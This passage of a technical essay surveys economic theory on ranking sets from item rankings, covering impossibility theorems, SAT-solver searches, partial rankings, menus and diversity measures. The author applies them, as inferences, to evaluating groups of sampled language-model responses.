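| Maxmin | {5, 1} ~ {5, 4, 1} ≻ {3} | No |
| Leximin | {3} ≻ {5, 1} ≻ {5, 4, 1} | No |
| Leximax | {5, 4, 1} ≻ {5, 1} ≻ {3} | No |
| Median-based | {5, 4, 1} ≻ {3}; the place of {5, 1} is open | No, but needs a ranking of pairs |
| Uniform expected utility | {5, 4, 1} ≻ {5, 1} ~ {3} if the utilities equal the numbers | Yes |
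| Hurwicz | {5, 1} ~ {5, 4, 1}; the place of {3} depends on α and the utilities | Yes |

Other utilities can change how the sets rank under a uniform distribution without changing the ranking of the individual responses. If response 1 is worth −100 and the others keep their values, the averages of {5, 1} and {5, 4, 1} fall to −47.5 and about −30, so {3} ranks first and {5, 1} last. If responses 5, 4, 3 and 1 are worth 100, 20, 10 and 0, then {5, 1} ranks first with an average of 50, followed by {5, 4, 1} with 40 and {3} with 10.

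However, no choice of utilities gives leximin's order. For {3} to beat {5, 1}, the utility of response 3 must be higher than the average utility of responses 5 and 1. For {5, 1} to beat {5, 4, 1}, the utility of response 4 must be lower than that average. Response 3 would then have a higher utility than response 4, which contradicts the ranking of response 4 above response 3.

### A mistaken characterisation of minmax and maxmin

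Pattanaik, Xu and Bossert (2000) proposed the minmax and maxmin rankings in *Choice under complete uncertainty*. They claimed that minmax is the only complete and transitive ranking that satisfies simple dominance, independence, simple uncertainty aversion and simple top monotonicity. They claimed the same for maxmin, with simple uncertainty appeal in place of simple uncertainty aversion and simple bottom monotonicity in place of simple top monotonicity. The survey by Barberà and colleagues repeats both results.

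Both are false. Arlegi (2003), in *A note on Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu's “Choice under complete uncertainty”*, showed that the two rules violate independence, one of the axioms in their characterisations. Minmax ranks {2} above {3, 1} because {2} has the better worst response. Adding a response 0 to both sets makes their worst responses the same, so minmax compares the best ones and ranks {3, 1, 0} above {2, 0}, which reverses the order. Maxmin fails similarly. It ranks {3, 1} above {2}, but adding a response 4 to both sets reverses this, and it ranks {4, 2} above {4, 3, 1}.

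A counterexample leaves open whether some other ranking satisfies the four axioms. The contradiction that Geist and Endriss found by computer rules out every transitive ranking, even an incomplete one, once there are four responses. For minmax's axioms, their proof by hand runs as follows:

1. Uncertainty aversion gives {3} ≻ {4, 2}. Adding 1 to both sets gives {3, 1} ≽ {4, 2, 1}, by independence.
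2. Simple dominance gives {2, 1} ≻ {1}. Adding 4 to both sets gives {4, 2, 1} ≽ {4, 1}, by independence.
3. Top monotonicity gives {4, 1} ≻ {3, 1}. With step 2, this makes {4, 2, 1} strictly better than {3, 1}, which contradicts step 1.

The contradiction needs all four axioms, and Geist and Endriss give a ranking that satisfies each combination of three.

Arlegi replaced independence with weaker conditions. The new list of axioms for minmax keeps uncertainty aversion and top monotonicity and adds monotone consistency, which requires that merging a set with one at least as good does not make it worse (if A ≽ B, then A ∪ B ≽ B). Together with simple dominance and robustness, these axioms determine minmax. Robustness requires that if A ≽ B and A ≽ C, then A ≽ B ∪ C.

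To see why the five axioms are enough, take a set with worst response w, best response b and some responses in between. By top monotonicity, {b, w} is at least as good as each pair made of w and another member of the set. The whole set is the union of these pairs, so by robustness {b, w} is at least as good as the whole set. In the other direction, uncertainty aversion implies that getting any one of the middling responses for certain is better than {b, w}. Monotone consistency therefore lets the judge add the middling responses to {b, w} one at a time without making the set worse. So the set ties with {b, w}, as in the best-and-worst lemma, but the proof doesn't use independence. By uncertainty aversion and simple dominance, the pair with the better worst response then ranks higher. If two pairs have the same worst response, the one with the better best response ranks higher by top monotonicity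 and simple dominance. The same argument works for maxmin, with uncertainty appeal and bottom monotonicity replacing uncertainty aversion and top monotonicity.

Minmax satisfies dominance, so Kannai and Peleg's theorem implies that it violates independence when there are at least six responses. The same is true of maxmin, leximin, leximax and uniform expected utility, and of median-based rules that rank every pair between its two members.

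### Degrees of uncertainty aversion

Simple uncertainty aversion either holds or fails, but *Relative uncertainty aversion and additively representable set rankings* (Bossert and Slinko, 2004) defines degrees of it for a family of rankings that satisfy dominance and a weaker form of independence. This form of independence applies only when two sets have the same worst response and gain a new best one, or have the same best response and gain a new worst one. Every set still ties with the pair of its best and worst members, but under this weaker condition complete and transitive rankings exist for any number of responses.

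An additional axiom, translation neutrality, makes the number of places between responses matter. If the best responses of two sets both move by one place in the item ranking, or the worst responses both do, the order of the sets must stay the same. Suppose a judge with five responses ranks {4, 1} above {2}. The first set could turn out two places better than the second or one place worse. Ordinary neutrality ignores distance, so it then also requires {5, 3} to beat {4}, where the possible gain is only one place. Translation neutrality does not require this.

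Each ranking in the family has a number γ between 0 and 1 that measures how willing the judge is to gamble. Replacing {4, 1} with {2} lowers the best response by two places and raises the worst by one, so the improvement in the worst response is one third of the total change. The judge prefers the safer set if this share is above γ, prefers the riskier set if it is below γ, and is indifferent if they are equal. A lower γ means more aversion to uncertainty. This ranks sets in the same order as scoring each one by γ times the position of its best response plus (1 − γ) times the position of its worst, which is the Hurwicz rule with positions in place of utilities.

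With four responses, there are exactly seven such rankings. All of them put {4} first, {4, 3} second, {2, 1} second to last and {1} last, and they differ only in how they order the other sets.

| γ | Place of {4, 1} | {3} against {4, 2} |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | Below {2} | {3} is better |
| 1/3 | Level with {2} | {3} is better |
| 5/12 | Between {2} and {3} | {3} is better |
| 1/2 | Between {2} and {3} | Equal |
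| 7/12 | Between {2} and {3} | {4, 2} is better |
| 2/3 | Level with {3} | {4, 2} is better |
| 5/6 | Above {3} | {4, 2} is better |

The first ranking is minmax and the last is maxmin. Only minmax satisfies simple uncertainty aversion in full, and only maxmin satisfies uncertainty appeal, so the other five of the seven attitudes satisfy neither axiom. For a given ranking of individual responses, Bossert and Slinko's formula gives 23 rankings when there are seven responses and 6,007 when there are a hundred.

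When there are four responses, someone who knows that a judge's ranking belongs to this family can identify it with at most two questions about sets. The first is whether the judge prefers {3} or {4, 2}. If the judge is indifferent, that answer alone identifies the ranking. If the judge prefers {3}, the second question is whether {4, 1} or {2} is better. If the judge prefers {4, 2}, the second question is whether {4, 1} or {3} is better.

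The weak point is the assumption that all places count equally. The step from a harmful answer to a poor one may matter far more than the step from a good answer to an excellent one. Counting places also makes the judge's preference depend on which other responses are on the list. A judge with γ = 1/2 prefers {4, 1} to {2}. If three responses ranked between 1 and 2 are added to the list, 2 is four places above 1 instead of one, and this gap's share of the distance from 1 to 4 rises from one third to two thirds. The judge then prefers {2}, although neither set has changed.

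### An adequate model or an uneven one

I infer that these results apply directly to a choice between two models, though the economists don't discuss language models. Suppose that, for some medical question, one model always gives an adequate answer, while the other sometimes gives an excellent answer and sometimes a harmful one. Everyone agrees that excellent is better than adequate, and adequate better than harmful.

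A judge with simple uncertainty aversion chooses the adequate model, and one with uncertainty appeal chooses the uneven model. Minmax and maxmin are complete, transitive rankings that match every item judgment and satisfy the extension rule and dominance, but minmax ranks the adequate model higher and maxmin ranks the uneven model higher. The item judgments and these conditions therefore don't imply that either model is better. More comparisons of single answers can't settle which model is better, because minmax and maxmin satisfy the same conditions for any item ranking without ties.

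Uncertainty aversion would settle the choice, but it is too broad as a general policy. A judge who adopted it would have to prefer a model that always gives a barely adequate answer, however good the other model's best answer was. The judge would also have to be just as cautious about naming a café, where the worst outcome is a dull name. Uniform expected utility can distinguish a dull worst answer from a harmful one. If an excellent answer has utility 10, an adequate one 3 and a dull one 1, a model that gives either an excellent or a dull answer averages 5.5 and is preferred to the adequate model. If its worst answer is instead harmful, with utility −50, its average falls to −20 and the adequate model is preferred.

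Minmax also gives less protection than its caution suggests. If the adequate model can produce the same harmful answer, however rarely, the two worst cases are equal, so a cautious judge compares only the best answers and, by top monotonicity, prefers the uneven model. This would often happen, since most language models have nearly the same set of possible responses. The judge needs the probabilities to take account of how often each model gives the harmful answer.

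## Computer searches and rankings of only some sets

Economists found most of the impossibility proofs described so far by hand, one combination of axioms at a time. Geist and Endriss instead gave a computer 20 axioms and had it test every combination. Like the earlier proofs, their search assumes that a ranking must cover every non-empty set of responses. Later work drops this assumption, which makes many of the contradictions avoidable. Without it, however, dominance and independence determine much less about how to rank groups of sampled responses.

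### Turning axioms into a satisfiability problem

Six responses form 63 non-empty sets. For each ordered pair of sets, A and B, Geist and Endriss introduce a variable that is true exactly when A is at least as good as B. This takes 3,969 variables, and another 36 record the item ranking. A set ranking is a choice of true or false for each variable.

An axiom becomes a long list of short conditions on these variables. Transitivity, for example, requires for all sets A, B and C that A ≽ B is false or B ≽ C is false or A ≽ C is true. That makes 250,047 conditions for six responses. Independence requires for all sets A and B, and every response x in neither of them, that A ≽ B is false or B ≽ A is true or A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x} is true.

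A satisfiability solver is a program that either finds values meeting all the conditions or proves that there are none. Here, such values would describe a ranking that satisfies the axioms. There are about 1.5 × 10^97 complete and transitive rankings of 63 sets, too many to test one by one, but a solver can rule out huge numbers of them at once. The solver took about five seconds to confirm that none satisfies both dominance and independence. Geist (2010), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Choice Theory*, reports that an earlier attempt with a general-purpose theorem prover was not very effective.

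The solver's answer covers only the number of responses in the encoding. Geist and Endriss proved that certain axioms still hold when responses are deleted, so any impossibility that involves only such axioms also holds for larger numbers of responses. Kannai and Peleg's impossibility is one example.

The theorem applies to axioms written in a particular logical form. These axioms can cover all sets and all responses, but they can require a response to exist only as a member of a set already mentioned. Dominance fits this form. Its first half can be written as "either A has a member that x does not beat, or A ∪ {x} is better than A". If deleting responses leaves A intact, that member also remains, so the condition still holds. An axiom requiring at least three different responses to exist would not fit, because deleting responses could make it false. All 20 axioms in the search fit the form.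 Geist and Endriss left out neutrality because they could not express it in their logical language.

### What the search found

Twenty axioms have about a million combinations, and the search covered each with up to eight responses. At one second per test, the nearly 8.5 million tests would have taken about 100 days. The program finished in roughly one day by skipping tests whose results it could infer. For instance, axioms that conflict still conflict when another is added.

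About 30% of the combinations (312,432) were inconsistent. They reduce to 84 minimal impossibility theorems, in which dropping any axiom or using fewer responses removes the contradiction. Of the 84, 43 need only three or four responses. Some of the theorems follow directly from others, so they aren't 84 independent results. Five theorems need eight responses, and for these the researchers used a faster solver that doesn't write out a proof for another program to check.

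All but one of the 84 theorems involve some form of independence, and the exception is the obvious clash between uncertainty aversion and uncertainty appeal. This pattern supports the economists who blame independence for the conflicts, although independence had many chances to appear because six of the 20 axioms were versions of it.

One of the new theorems concerns a judge who is averse to uncertainty. Arlegi's axioms for the minmax rule include simple uncertainty aversion, simple top monotonicity and monotone consistency (merging a set with one at least as good does not make it worse). Geist and Endriss found that these three become contradictory with four responses if the judge also accepts bottom independence, here in a weak form: adding a response worse than everything in two sets must not reverse their order. With larger numbers for better responses, a short proof runs as follows:

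1. Uncertainty aversion gives {3} ≻ {4, 2}. Adding 1 to both sets gives {3, 1} ≽ {4, 2, 1}, by bottom independence.
2. Uncertainty aversion also gives {2} ≻ {4, 1}. Merging the two sets gives {4, 2, 1} ≽ {4, 1}, by monotone consistency.
3. Together these give {3, 1} ≽ {4, 1}, but top monotonicity requires {4, 1} ≻ {3, 1}.

The proof uses transitivity but not completeness, so the impossibility holds even if some sets are unranked. The proof doesn't use dominance either, whereas every earlier impossibility theorem that Geist and Endriss knew of did.

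Another of their theorems combines Kannai and Peleg's two axioms, dominance and independence, with an attitude toward uncertainty. If the judge has either simple uncertainty aversion or simple uncertainty appeal, the two axioms conflict even when there are only four responses and the ranking is incomplete. A judge who keeps both axioms therefore can't consistently prefer safe responses or consistently prefer gambles. The best-and-worst ranking avoids this conflict because it leaves {3} and {4, 2} unranked.

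The method could also help developers design a set-level reward, though this is an inference, since Geist and Endriss don't discuss language models. Before training, a developer could encode the properties the reward should have and check whether they are compatible for a small number of responses. If they are, the solver also produces an example of a ranking with those properties.

### Leaving out one set

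Maly studies cases where only some sets need to be ranked. An axiom then applies only if every set it involves is among those to be ranked.

Leaving out a single set can be enough to make dominance, independence and the extension rule compatible. Maly gives an example with six responses, numbered from 1 (worst) to 6 (best), that leaves out only the set {2, 1}. Some complete and transitive ranking of the other 62 sets satisfies all three conditions.

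The missing set, {2, 1}, matters because Kannai and Peleg's proof relies on {3, 2, 1} being better than {1}. Dominance establishes this in two steps, from {1} to {2, 1} and from {2, 1} to {3, 2, 1}, and neither step is possible without {2, 1}. Going through {3, 1} instead doesn't work, because dominance doesn't cover adding 2 to {3, 1}, where it is neither a new best nor a new worst response. Leaving out a set that contains both 6 and 1 would not remove the contradiction, since the proof never uses such a set.

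Leaving out one set avoids the contradiction only when there are exactly six responses. If there are seven and the ranking leaves out one set, removing any member of that set from the seven leaves six responses whose 63 sets are all ranked, so the contradiction returns. With more responses, the ranking must leave out more sets.

Strict independence behaves similarly. It conflicts with dominance when a ranking covers all seven sets of three responses, but Maly gives a ranking that satisfies both once {3} is left out:

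{3, 2} ≻ {2} ≻ {3, 2, 1} ≻ {3, 1} ≻ {2, 1} ≻ {1}.

Here 3 is the best response. If the left-out response were the middle one, the contradiction would remain, because the proof never uses the middle response on its own. The same list of sets can therefore avoid the contradiction under one item ranking but not under another.

### How hard it is to tell which lists work

Maly asks how difficult it is for a computer to decide whether a given list of sets has a suitable ranking. The answer depends on whether the item ranking is already known. A developer who chooses which groups to score after annotators have ranked the responses needs the list to work for only one item ranking. A developer who chooses beforehand needs it to work for every ranking the annotators might give. (Maly's own example is a voting method, which has to be fixed before anyone votes.)

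| Set ranking and axioms | One known item ranking | Every possible item ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Complete; dominance with independence or strict independence | Hard to find, easy to check (NP-complete) | Probably harder still (Π₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Incomplete; dominance with independence | Always exists | Always exists |
| Incomplete; dominance with strict independence | Easy (polynomial time) | Failure is easy to demonstrate, success is hard to confirm (coNP-complete) |

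In the first case, anyone can quickly check that a proposed set ranking satisfies the axioms, but no known algorithm finds one quickly for every list. If the list has to work for every item ranking, a suitable set ranking must exist for each one, and ten responses have 3,628,800 possible rankings. Even someone who knows that a list works may have no short way to prove it.

Incomplete rankings are easier to find than complete ones. The best-and-worst ranking satisfies dominance and independence on any list of sets. If independence must be strict and the item ranking is known, a fast procedure either builds an incomplete ranking or shows that none exists. If the list must work for every possible item ranking, one item ranking with no suitable incomplete ranking of the sets is enough to prove that the list fails, but confirming that there is no such item ranking can be slow.

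These results describe the worst cases as lists grow long. Small problems can still be solved quickly; for example, the test of 63 sets took five seconds. But the results make it very unlikely that developers could use any simple test to determine which lists are safe.

Simple tests do exist for some special kinds of list. *Preference Orders on Families of Sets* (Maly, Truszczyński and Woltran, 2019) considers items joined by links, where only connected groups need ranking. One example is a research building where each team must get adjoining rooms. If all the items are connected to one another, directly or indirectly, dominance and strict independence are compatible for every item ranking exactly when the links form no loops. They are compatible for at least one item ranking exactly when no loop has an odd number of items. Rooms along a single corridor form no loops, so the two conditions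 are compatible for every ranking of the rooms. Three rooms that all adjoin one another form an odd loop, and since every group of them is connected, this is the three-item impossibility again.

### Groups of exactly k responses

Developers who judge a model by several samples per prompt often compare groups of the same size. If every group has exactly k different responses, dominance has no effect, because it only compares a group with a larger one. Independence has no effect either, because it compares two groups before and after each gains a response, and the enlarged groups aren't among those being ranked. These two axioms therefore allow any ranking, even one that puts the group of the k worst responses first. If k is at least two, the extension rule also has no effect, because there are no one-response groups to compare.

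Comparing groups of four with groups of eight doesn't change this, because no group is exactly one response larger than another. Maly points out that dominance can also be stated for adding several responses at once. The two versions are equivalent when every set is ranked, but here only the version for several responses has any effect. It requires that adding four responses to a group of four makes the group better if all the new responses are better than the original ones.

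Many comparisons between groups of equal size rely instead on the replacement principle, which requires a group to improve when a better response from outside the group replaces one of its members. Geist and Endriss describe a weaker version, which requires only that the group not get worse. They credit Puppe with showing that this version is equivalent to a condition close to one proposed by Amartya Sen: a group is at least as good as another if their members can be paired off so that each member of the first is at least as good as its partner.

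With four responses and groups of two, the replacement principle and transitivity settle 14 of the 15 comparisons. For example, {4, 3} beats {4, 2}, which beats both {4, 1} and {3, 2}. The only open comparison is between {4, 1}, the best and worst responses, and {3, 2}, the two middle ones. As with the adequate and uneven models, the answer depends on the judge's attitude to uncertainty.

The principle settles a smaller share of comparisons as groups grow. It settles 155 of the 190 comparisons (about 82%) between groups of three drawn from six responses, but only about 42% of those between groups of eight drawn from sixteen.

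It does at least rank {4, 3, 1} above {4, 2, 1}, which dominance and independence together force to tie.

Economists who study matching call the principle responsiveness. Bossert (1995), in *Preference Extension Rules for Ranking Sets of Alternatives with a Fixed Cardinality*, combined it with neutrality, which requires that only positions in the item ranking matter. If there are at least 2k + 1 responses, the only complete and transitive rankings of groups of k responses that satisfy both principles compare groups one position at a time, in a fixed order. For example, a judge might first compare the third-best members of two groups, then the best members if the third-best are the same, and so on through all k positions.

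For groups of two from five responses, the replacement principle settles every comparison except those where one pair lies strictly inside the other, as {4, 2} lies inside {5, 1}. Neutrality requires all of these comparisons to go the same way. They can't be ties, since {5, 1} would then tie with both {4, 3} and {4, 2}, although {4, 3} is better than {4, 2}. So the ranking must either always put the outer pair higher, by comparing the best members first, or always put the inner pair higher, by comparing the worst members first.

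Bossert lists elections of fixed-size committees, matching and decisions under ignorance as uses for such rankings. The rules look too rigid for sampled responses, though this is again an inference. Groups of eight have 40,320 such rules, one for each order in which the positions can be compared. Under every rule, a tiny advantage at the position compared first outweighs large disadvantages at the other seven. Average scores satisfy the replacement principle without this rigidity, but they violate neutrality because they depend on how much better one response is than another.

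Recovering a ranking of single responses from judgments of groups is easier than deriving group judgments from a ranking of single responses. Ravier, Konieczny and colleagues, in *From order lifting to social ranking*, examine a method that compares two responses by adding each to the same groups of other responses and counting which one's groups are preferred more often. They prove that if the group judgments come from minmax, maxmin, leximin, leximax or a sum of positional scores, the method never ranks a worse response above a better one. This holds even when many of the group judgments are missing, though some responses may then be tied.

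### Samples with duplicates

A set contains each member only once, but a model can give the same response several times. The set of its responses is {x, y} whether it gives x seven times and y once or x once and y seven times. A sample of eight responses can therefore become a set of two, which isn't on a list of sets with exactly eight members. With ten equally likely responses, eight samples include at least one duplicate about 98% of the time. Exact duplicates are rarer among long answers, but common when the answer is a single word or a choice from a short list.

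Multisets, which can contain several copies of the same item, solve this problem. Sertel and Slinko, in *Ranking Committees, Income Streams or Multisets*, study multisets of a fixed size. Their consistency condition requires that members shared by two multisets make no difference to how the two compare. If {4, 1} ranks above {3, 2}, for example, then {4, 1, x} must rank above {3, 2, x} for every x. This condition is somewhat stronger than a replacement principle for multisets.

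Allowing duplicates raises the question of risk with fewer responses. The replacement principle completely ranks the three sets of two that can be formed from three responses. If duplicates are allowed, there are six multisets of two, and the principle leaves only the comparison between {3, 1} and {2, 2} open. Sertel and Slinko call a judge who prefers {3, 1} risk-loving and one who prefers {2, 2} risk-avoiding.

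They also prove that with three responses, every consistent ranking of groups of k can be produced by adding up utilities, which gives the same order as averaging them because the groups are the same size. If the best response is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0, the ranking depends only on the value of the middle one, γ, which lies between 0 and 1. For groups of eight, different values of γ produce only 43 different rankings, of which 22 have no ties. Comparing eight middling responses with five of the best and three of the worst shows whether γ is above or below 5/8.

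With four responses, a judge can rank pairs consistently in ways that no utilities reproduce. Suppose the judge prefers {3, 3} to {4, 2} and {2, 2} to {3, 1}, but {4, 1} to {3, 2}. The first two preferences imply that 3 and 2 have a higher total utility than 4 and 1, which contradicts the third. The problem shows up as soon as the judge has to rank groups of three. Adding a shared response to each comparison gives

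{4, 2, 1} ≻ {3, 2, 2} ≻ {3, 3, 1} ≻ {4, 2, 1},

which is a cycle. Sertel and Slinko prove that every tie-free ranking that no utilities can reproduce breaks down in this way at some larger group size. A developer who wants a consistent, tie-free ranking at every sample size therefore has to rank samples as average utility does.

The consistency condition is strong for model responses because it rules out any preference for variety. If 4 is better than 3, {4, 4} must rank above {4, 3}. This ranking suits someone who receives one response from the set at random, but not necessarily someone who reads both or picks one.

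## Proofs about responses shown together or offered as a choice

Dominance is no longer a reasonable requirement when a user receives every response in a set or picks one of them, because a weak extra response may be welcome or easy to ignore. Economists have separate theorems for these two cases and apply them to committees, menus and endangered species. The applications to language models below are inferences unless they are attributed to a named source.

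### Adding up the values of responses

If the user receives every response in a set, the simplest way to rank sets is to assign each response a value and compare the totals. This additive ranking satisfies strict independence but violates dominance.

An item ranking isn't enough to compute totals. If a is better than b and b is better than c, {a} may be better or worse than {b, c}, depending on the size of the gaps. The ranking also doesn't show which responses are worth having at all. Bradley-Terry scores measure the gaps but have no natural zero. Suppose one response scores 4 and two others score 2 and 1, so the single response beats the pair 4 to 3. Adding 5 to every score changes none of the predicted item judgments, but the pair now wins 13 to 9. Totals of these scores can therefore only compare lists of the same length.

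*Dichotomous Preferences and Power Set Extensions* (Arlegi and Dimitrov, 2008) studies judges who know only whether each item is good or bad. The paper assumes that adding an item of the same kind to each of two sets never changes their order, and that a good item helps and a bad item hurts in at least one case. These assumptions imply that a set with more good items and fewer bad ones is better, but they don't determine how to trade off good items against bad ones. One further axiom leads to ranking sets by the number of good items minus the number of bad ones. A different axiom leads to ranking sets with fewer bad items higher, using the number of good items only to break ties. A list of five sound medical claims and one false one beats a single sound claim under the first rule but loses to it under the second.

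A judge can also compare sets directly. Economists then ask whether each response can be given a value so that adding up the values in each set reproduces the judge's ranking. De Finetti listed conditions that every such ranking meets if no value is negative. Under these conditions, no set is worse than the empty set, the full set is better than the empty set, and adding the same new responses to two sets never changes how they compare. Barberà and colleagues report that, for a complete and transitive ranking of the sets drawn from up to four responses, these conditions guarantee that suitable values exist, but that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found a counterexample with five.

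Here is a version of it with numbers. Suppose five responses are worth 10, 6, 5, 2 and 1, and a judge starts by ranking sets by their totals. Four ties arise between sets with no member in common. The judge breaks each one as follows, and does the same when both sets gain the same responses:

- {6} ≻ {5, 1}
- {5, 2} ≻ {6, 1}
- {10, 1} ≻ {6, 5}
- {6, 5, 1} ≻ {10, 2}

The resulting ranking meets all of de Finetti's conditions, but no values reproduce it. The four winning sets together contain 10 and 2 once each and 6, 5 and 1 twice each, and so do the four losing sets. The two groups therefore have the same combined total whatever the responses are worth, but the winners' combined total would have to be higher, because each winning set must have a higher total than the set it beats. Barberà and colleagues note that an infinite list of conditions can rule out such patterns in general.

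### Responses that interact

Additive values assume that a response is worth the same whatever else is on the list. Barberà and colleagues give a ranking that breaks this assumption, even though every extra response is welcome:

{x, y, z} ≻ {x, y} ≻ {x, z} ≻ {y, z} ≻ {z} ≻ {y} ≻ {x}.

The responses x and y are the two worst on their own, but together they form the best pair. x could be a list of ingredients and y the matching cooking instructions, while z is a complete but mediocre recipe. Redundancy has the opposite effect, since a second gift idea adds little if it is nearly the same as the first.

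Moretti and Tsoukiàs (2011), in *Ranking Sets of Possibly Interacting Objects Using Shapley Extensions*, ask how much interaction a set ranking can allow while respecting the item ranking. In their example, a hiker ranks water above orange juice and juice above a sandwich, but would rather pack water and a sandwich than water and juice. The replacement principle rules out this preference because it requires a pair to get worse when a sandwich replaces the juice.

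They measure each item's contribution by its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. Imagine building up the full set one item at a time, in random order. The Shapley value of x is the average amount by which x raises the score when its turn comes:

φ(x) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {x}) − v(S)].

Here v(S) is the score of set S, |S| is the number of items in S, n is the total number of items, and the sum is over every set S that doesn't contain x, including the empty set. A set ranking is a Shapley extension if, for every way of scoring the sets that agrees with the ranking, the Shapley values put the items in the same order as the ranking puts the one-item sets.

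One of their examples has three items, with 3 the best:

{3, 2, 1} ≻ {3} ≻ {2} ≻ {3, 1} ≻ {3, 2} ≻ {1} ≻ {2, 1}.

Item 2 is better than item 1, but {3, 1} beats {3, 2}. With three items, the difference between the two Shapley values is

φ(2) − φ(1) = ½[v({2}) − v({1})] + ½[v({3, 2}) − v({3, 1})].

The second bracket is negative. But the drop from {3, 1} to {3, 2} lies inside the larger drop from {2} to {1}, so the whole expression is positive for any scores that fit the ranking.

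This allows less interaction than it seems to. The formula implies that with three items, such a reversal is possible only if the better item alone is at least as good as the pair containing the worse one. The hiker would have to like juice alone at least as much as water and a sandwich together, and few hikers do. The same problem arises with near-copies. Suppose gift idea b is a slightly worse copy of a, and c is a different idea that is slightly worse than b. A user who receives two ideas may well prefer {a, c} to {a, b}, but the formula rules out this preference because b alone isn't as good as {a, c}.

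With more items, another comparison can offset a reversal. Moretti and Tsoukiàs give a ranking in which 2 is better than 1 and {3, 1} beats {3, 2}, but {4, 2} beats {4, 1} by the same margin, so the Shapley values still put 2 above 1. Without item 4, nothing offsets the reversal, and the ranking of the remaining sets is no longer a Shapley extension. They also prove that if larger sets are never worse than their subsets, a ranking that remains a Shapley extension for every selection of the items must satisfy the replacement principle. The method can be used to check whether a set ranking is compatible with an item ranking, but not to find which responses complement each other.

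### A menu is worth its best member

If the user picks one response and cares only about that one, a set is as good as its best member. A ranking of single responses then determines every comparison between sets, however many responses there are.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, characterised this rule with a single condition on complete and transitive rankings of menus: if A ≽ B, then A ~ A ∪ B. Adding the options in B gains nothing if B is no better than the existing menu. To see why this condition is enough, let x be the best response on its own, and let y and z be other responses in the menu. Since {x} ≽ {y}, the condition gives {x} ~ {x, y}. Then {x, y} ≽ {z}, so {x, y} ~ {x, y, z}, and so on until {x} ties with the whole menu.

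Under this rule, two drafts are never better than the best one alone, so an assistant has no reason to offer several unless it is unsure which one the user will like.

### Keeping options open

Kreps also studied people who don't yet know what they will want. A diner may prefer a menu with both steak and salad to either dish alone, which the best-member rule doesn't allow. In the more general theorem, a set is at least as good as each of its subsets, and if adding B to A gains nothing, then adding B to a larger set that contains A gains nothing either. A complete and transitive ranking of finite menus meets these two conditions exactly when some probabilities p(s) and utilities u(x, s) reproduce it through the formula

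V(A) = Σ p(s) · max u(x, s),

where the maximum is over the members x of A and the sum is over possible future tastes s. The person acts as if each taste had some probability and they would choose their favourite once they knew their taste.

The conditions are weak. If no two sets tie, the second condition never applies, so the formula fits any ranking in which larger sets beat their subsets, including that of someone who simply enjoys having options. The ranking also doesn't determine the probabilities, since halving p(s) and doubling the utilities for that taste leaves V unchanged. Ahn and Sarver (2013) show that combining choices between menus with the later choices from them, such as how often the diner orders steak, identifies both the probabilities and the size of the utilities.

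For a deployed model, s can stand for a type of user instead of a future mood, and p(s) for that type's share of all users. *Unified Slate and Top-k User Modeling Under the Mixed Multinomial Logit Model* (Krause and Oosterhuis, 2026) similarly uses a mixture of tastes to model choices in recommendation systems. If one set of scores describes a user's tastes, as in the Bradley-Terry model, the k highest-scoring items always form the list most likely to contain something the user picks, but this isn't always true with a mixture of tastes.

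They adapt an example about restaurants. A diner wants Italian food half the time and Chinese food half the time, and has no favourites within either cuisine. If there are ten Italian restaurants and five Chinese ones, each Italian restaurant gets 5% of the visits and each Chinese one gets 10%. A list of the five most visited restaurants is then entirely Chinese, so it doesn't help the diner when they want Italian food, which is half the time.

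### Counting the options

Some economists value choice for its own sake. Pattanaik and Xu proved in 1990 that three axioms reduce this to counting, as Barberà and colleagues report:

- Menus with only one option are equally good, since neither offers a choice: {x} ~ {y}.
- Two options offer more freedom than one: {x, y} ≻ {x}.
- Adding the same option to two menus never changes how they compare.

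Any transitive ranking that satisfies all three axioms ranks menus by their number of options. The first axiom makes all single options tie. The third keeps {x} and {y} tied when z is added to both, so {x, z} ~ {y, z}. By transitivity, all pairs then tie, and the same reasoning applies to menus of three, and so on. The second axiom ranks a pair above a single option, and the third extends this to larger menus, so a menu with more options always ranks higher.

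Amartya Sen objected to the first axiom, arguing that someone who may only walk home has more effective freedom than someone who may only hop home on one leg, although each has one option. A second objection is that counting ignores similarity, so 98 phrasings of one answer would offer more freedom than two different answers. Pattanaik and Xu themselves found the rule too naive.

Jones and Sugden, who introduced the first axiom nearly a decade before Pattanaik and Xu, also considered what reasonable people might want. On this view, adding an option increases freedom if at least one reasonable person would like it best, and otherwise changes nothing. This conflicts with the first axiom if every reasonable person prefers x to y. Adding x to {y} increases freedom, so {x, y} ≻ {y}. Adding y to {x} changes nothing, so {x, y} ~ {x}. Together these imply {x} ≻ {y}, but the first axiom requires {x}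 ~ {y}.

### Measuring similarity

In 2000, Pattanaik and Xu proposed a simple reply to the similarity objection, which is to group similar options before counting. Their measure is the smallest number of groups a set can be divided into so that all options in each group are similar to each other. All 98 phrasings then count as one, but the measure doesn't account for degrees of similarity.

In *On Diversity*, Weitzman (1992) used numerical distances instead. In the simplest version, each new item increases the set's diversity by its distance from the nearest item already there. The total can depend on the order in which items are added. Suppose a short, a medium and a long answer sit at 0, 1 and 2 on a scale of length, and the first answer counts for 10. Adding them from short to long gives 10 + 1 + 1 = 12, but adding the long one before the medium one gives 10 + 2 + 1 = 13. For the order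 never to matter, the two largest distances among any three items must be equal, as they are in an evolutionary tree. Weitzman also proposed a more general formula, but Nehring and Puppe, in *Diversity*, object that under it an item can add more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it.

*A Theory of Diversity* (2002) assigns a weight to each attribute and counts it once if at least one member of the set has it. A whale and a rhinoceros are both mammals, so together they are worth less than the sum of their separate values. A whale and a shark share no attribute in this simple example, so together they are worth the full sum. An extra item never lowers the total, and it adds the same amount or less as the set grows. This suits a user choosing among drafts, who loses nothing when a near-copy is added to the list.

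### Two kinds of user

The next example shows why averaged judgments of single responses can't replace this information. Response a and its near-copy a′ please the same half of a model's users, and response b pleases only the other half. A pleased user counts as 1 and any other user as 0.

| Offered | First half of users | Second half of users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| a′ | 1 | 0 | ½ |
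| b | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| a and a′, user picks | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| a and b, user picks | 1 | 1 | 1 |

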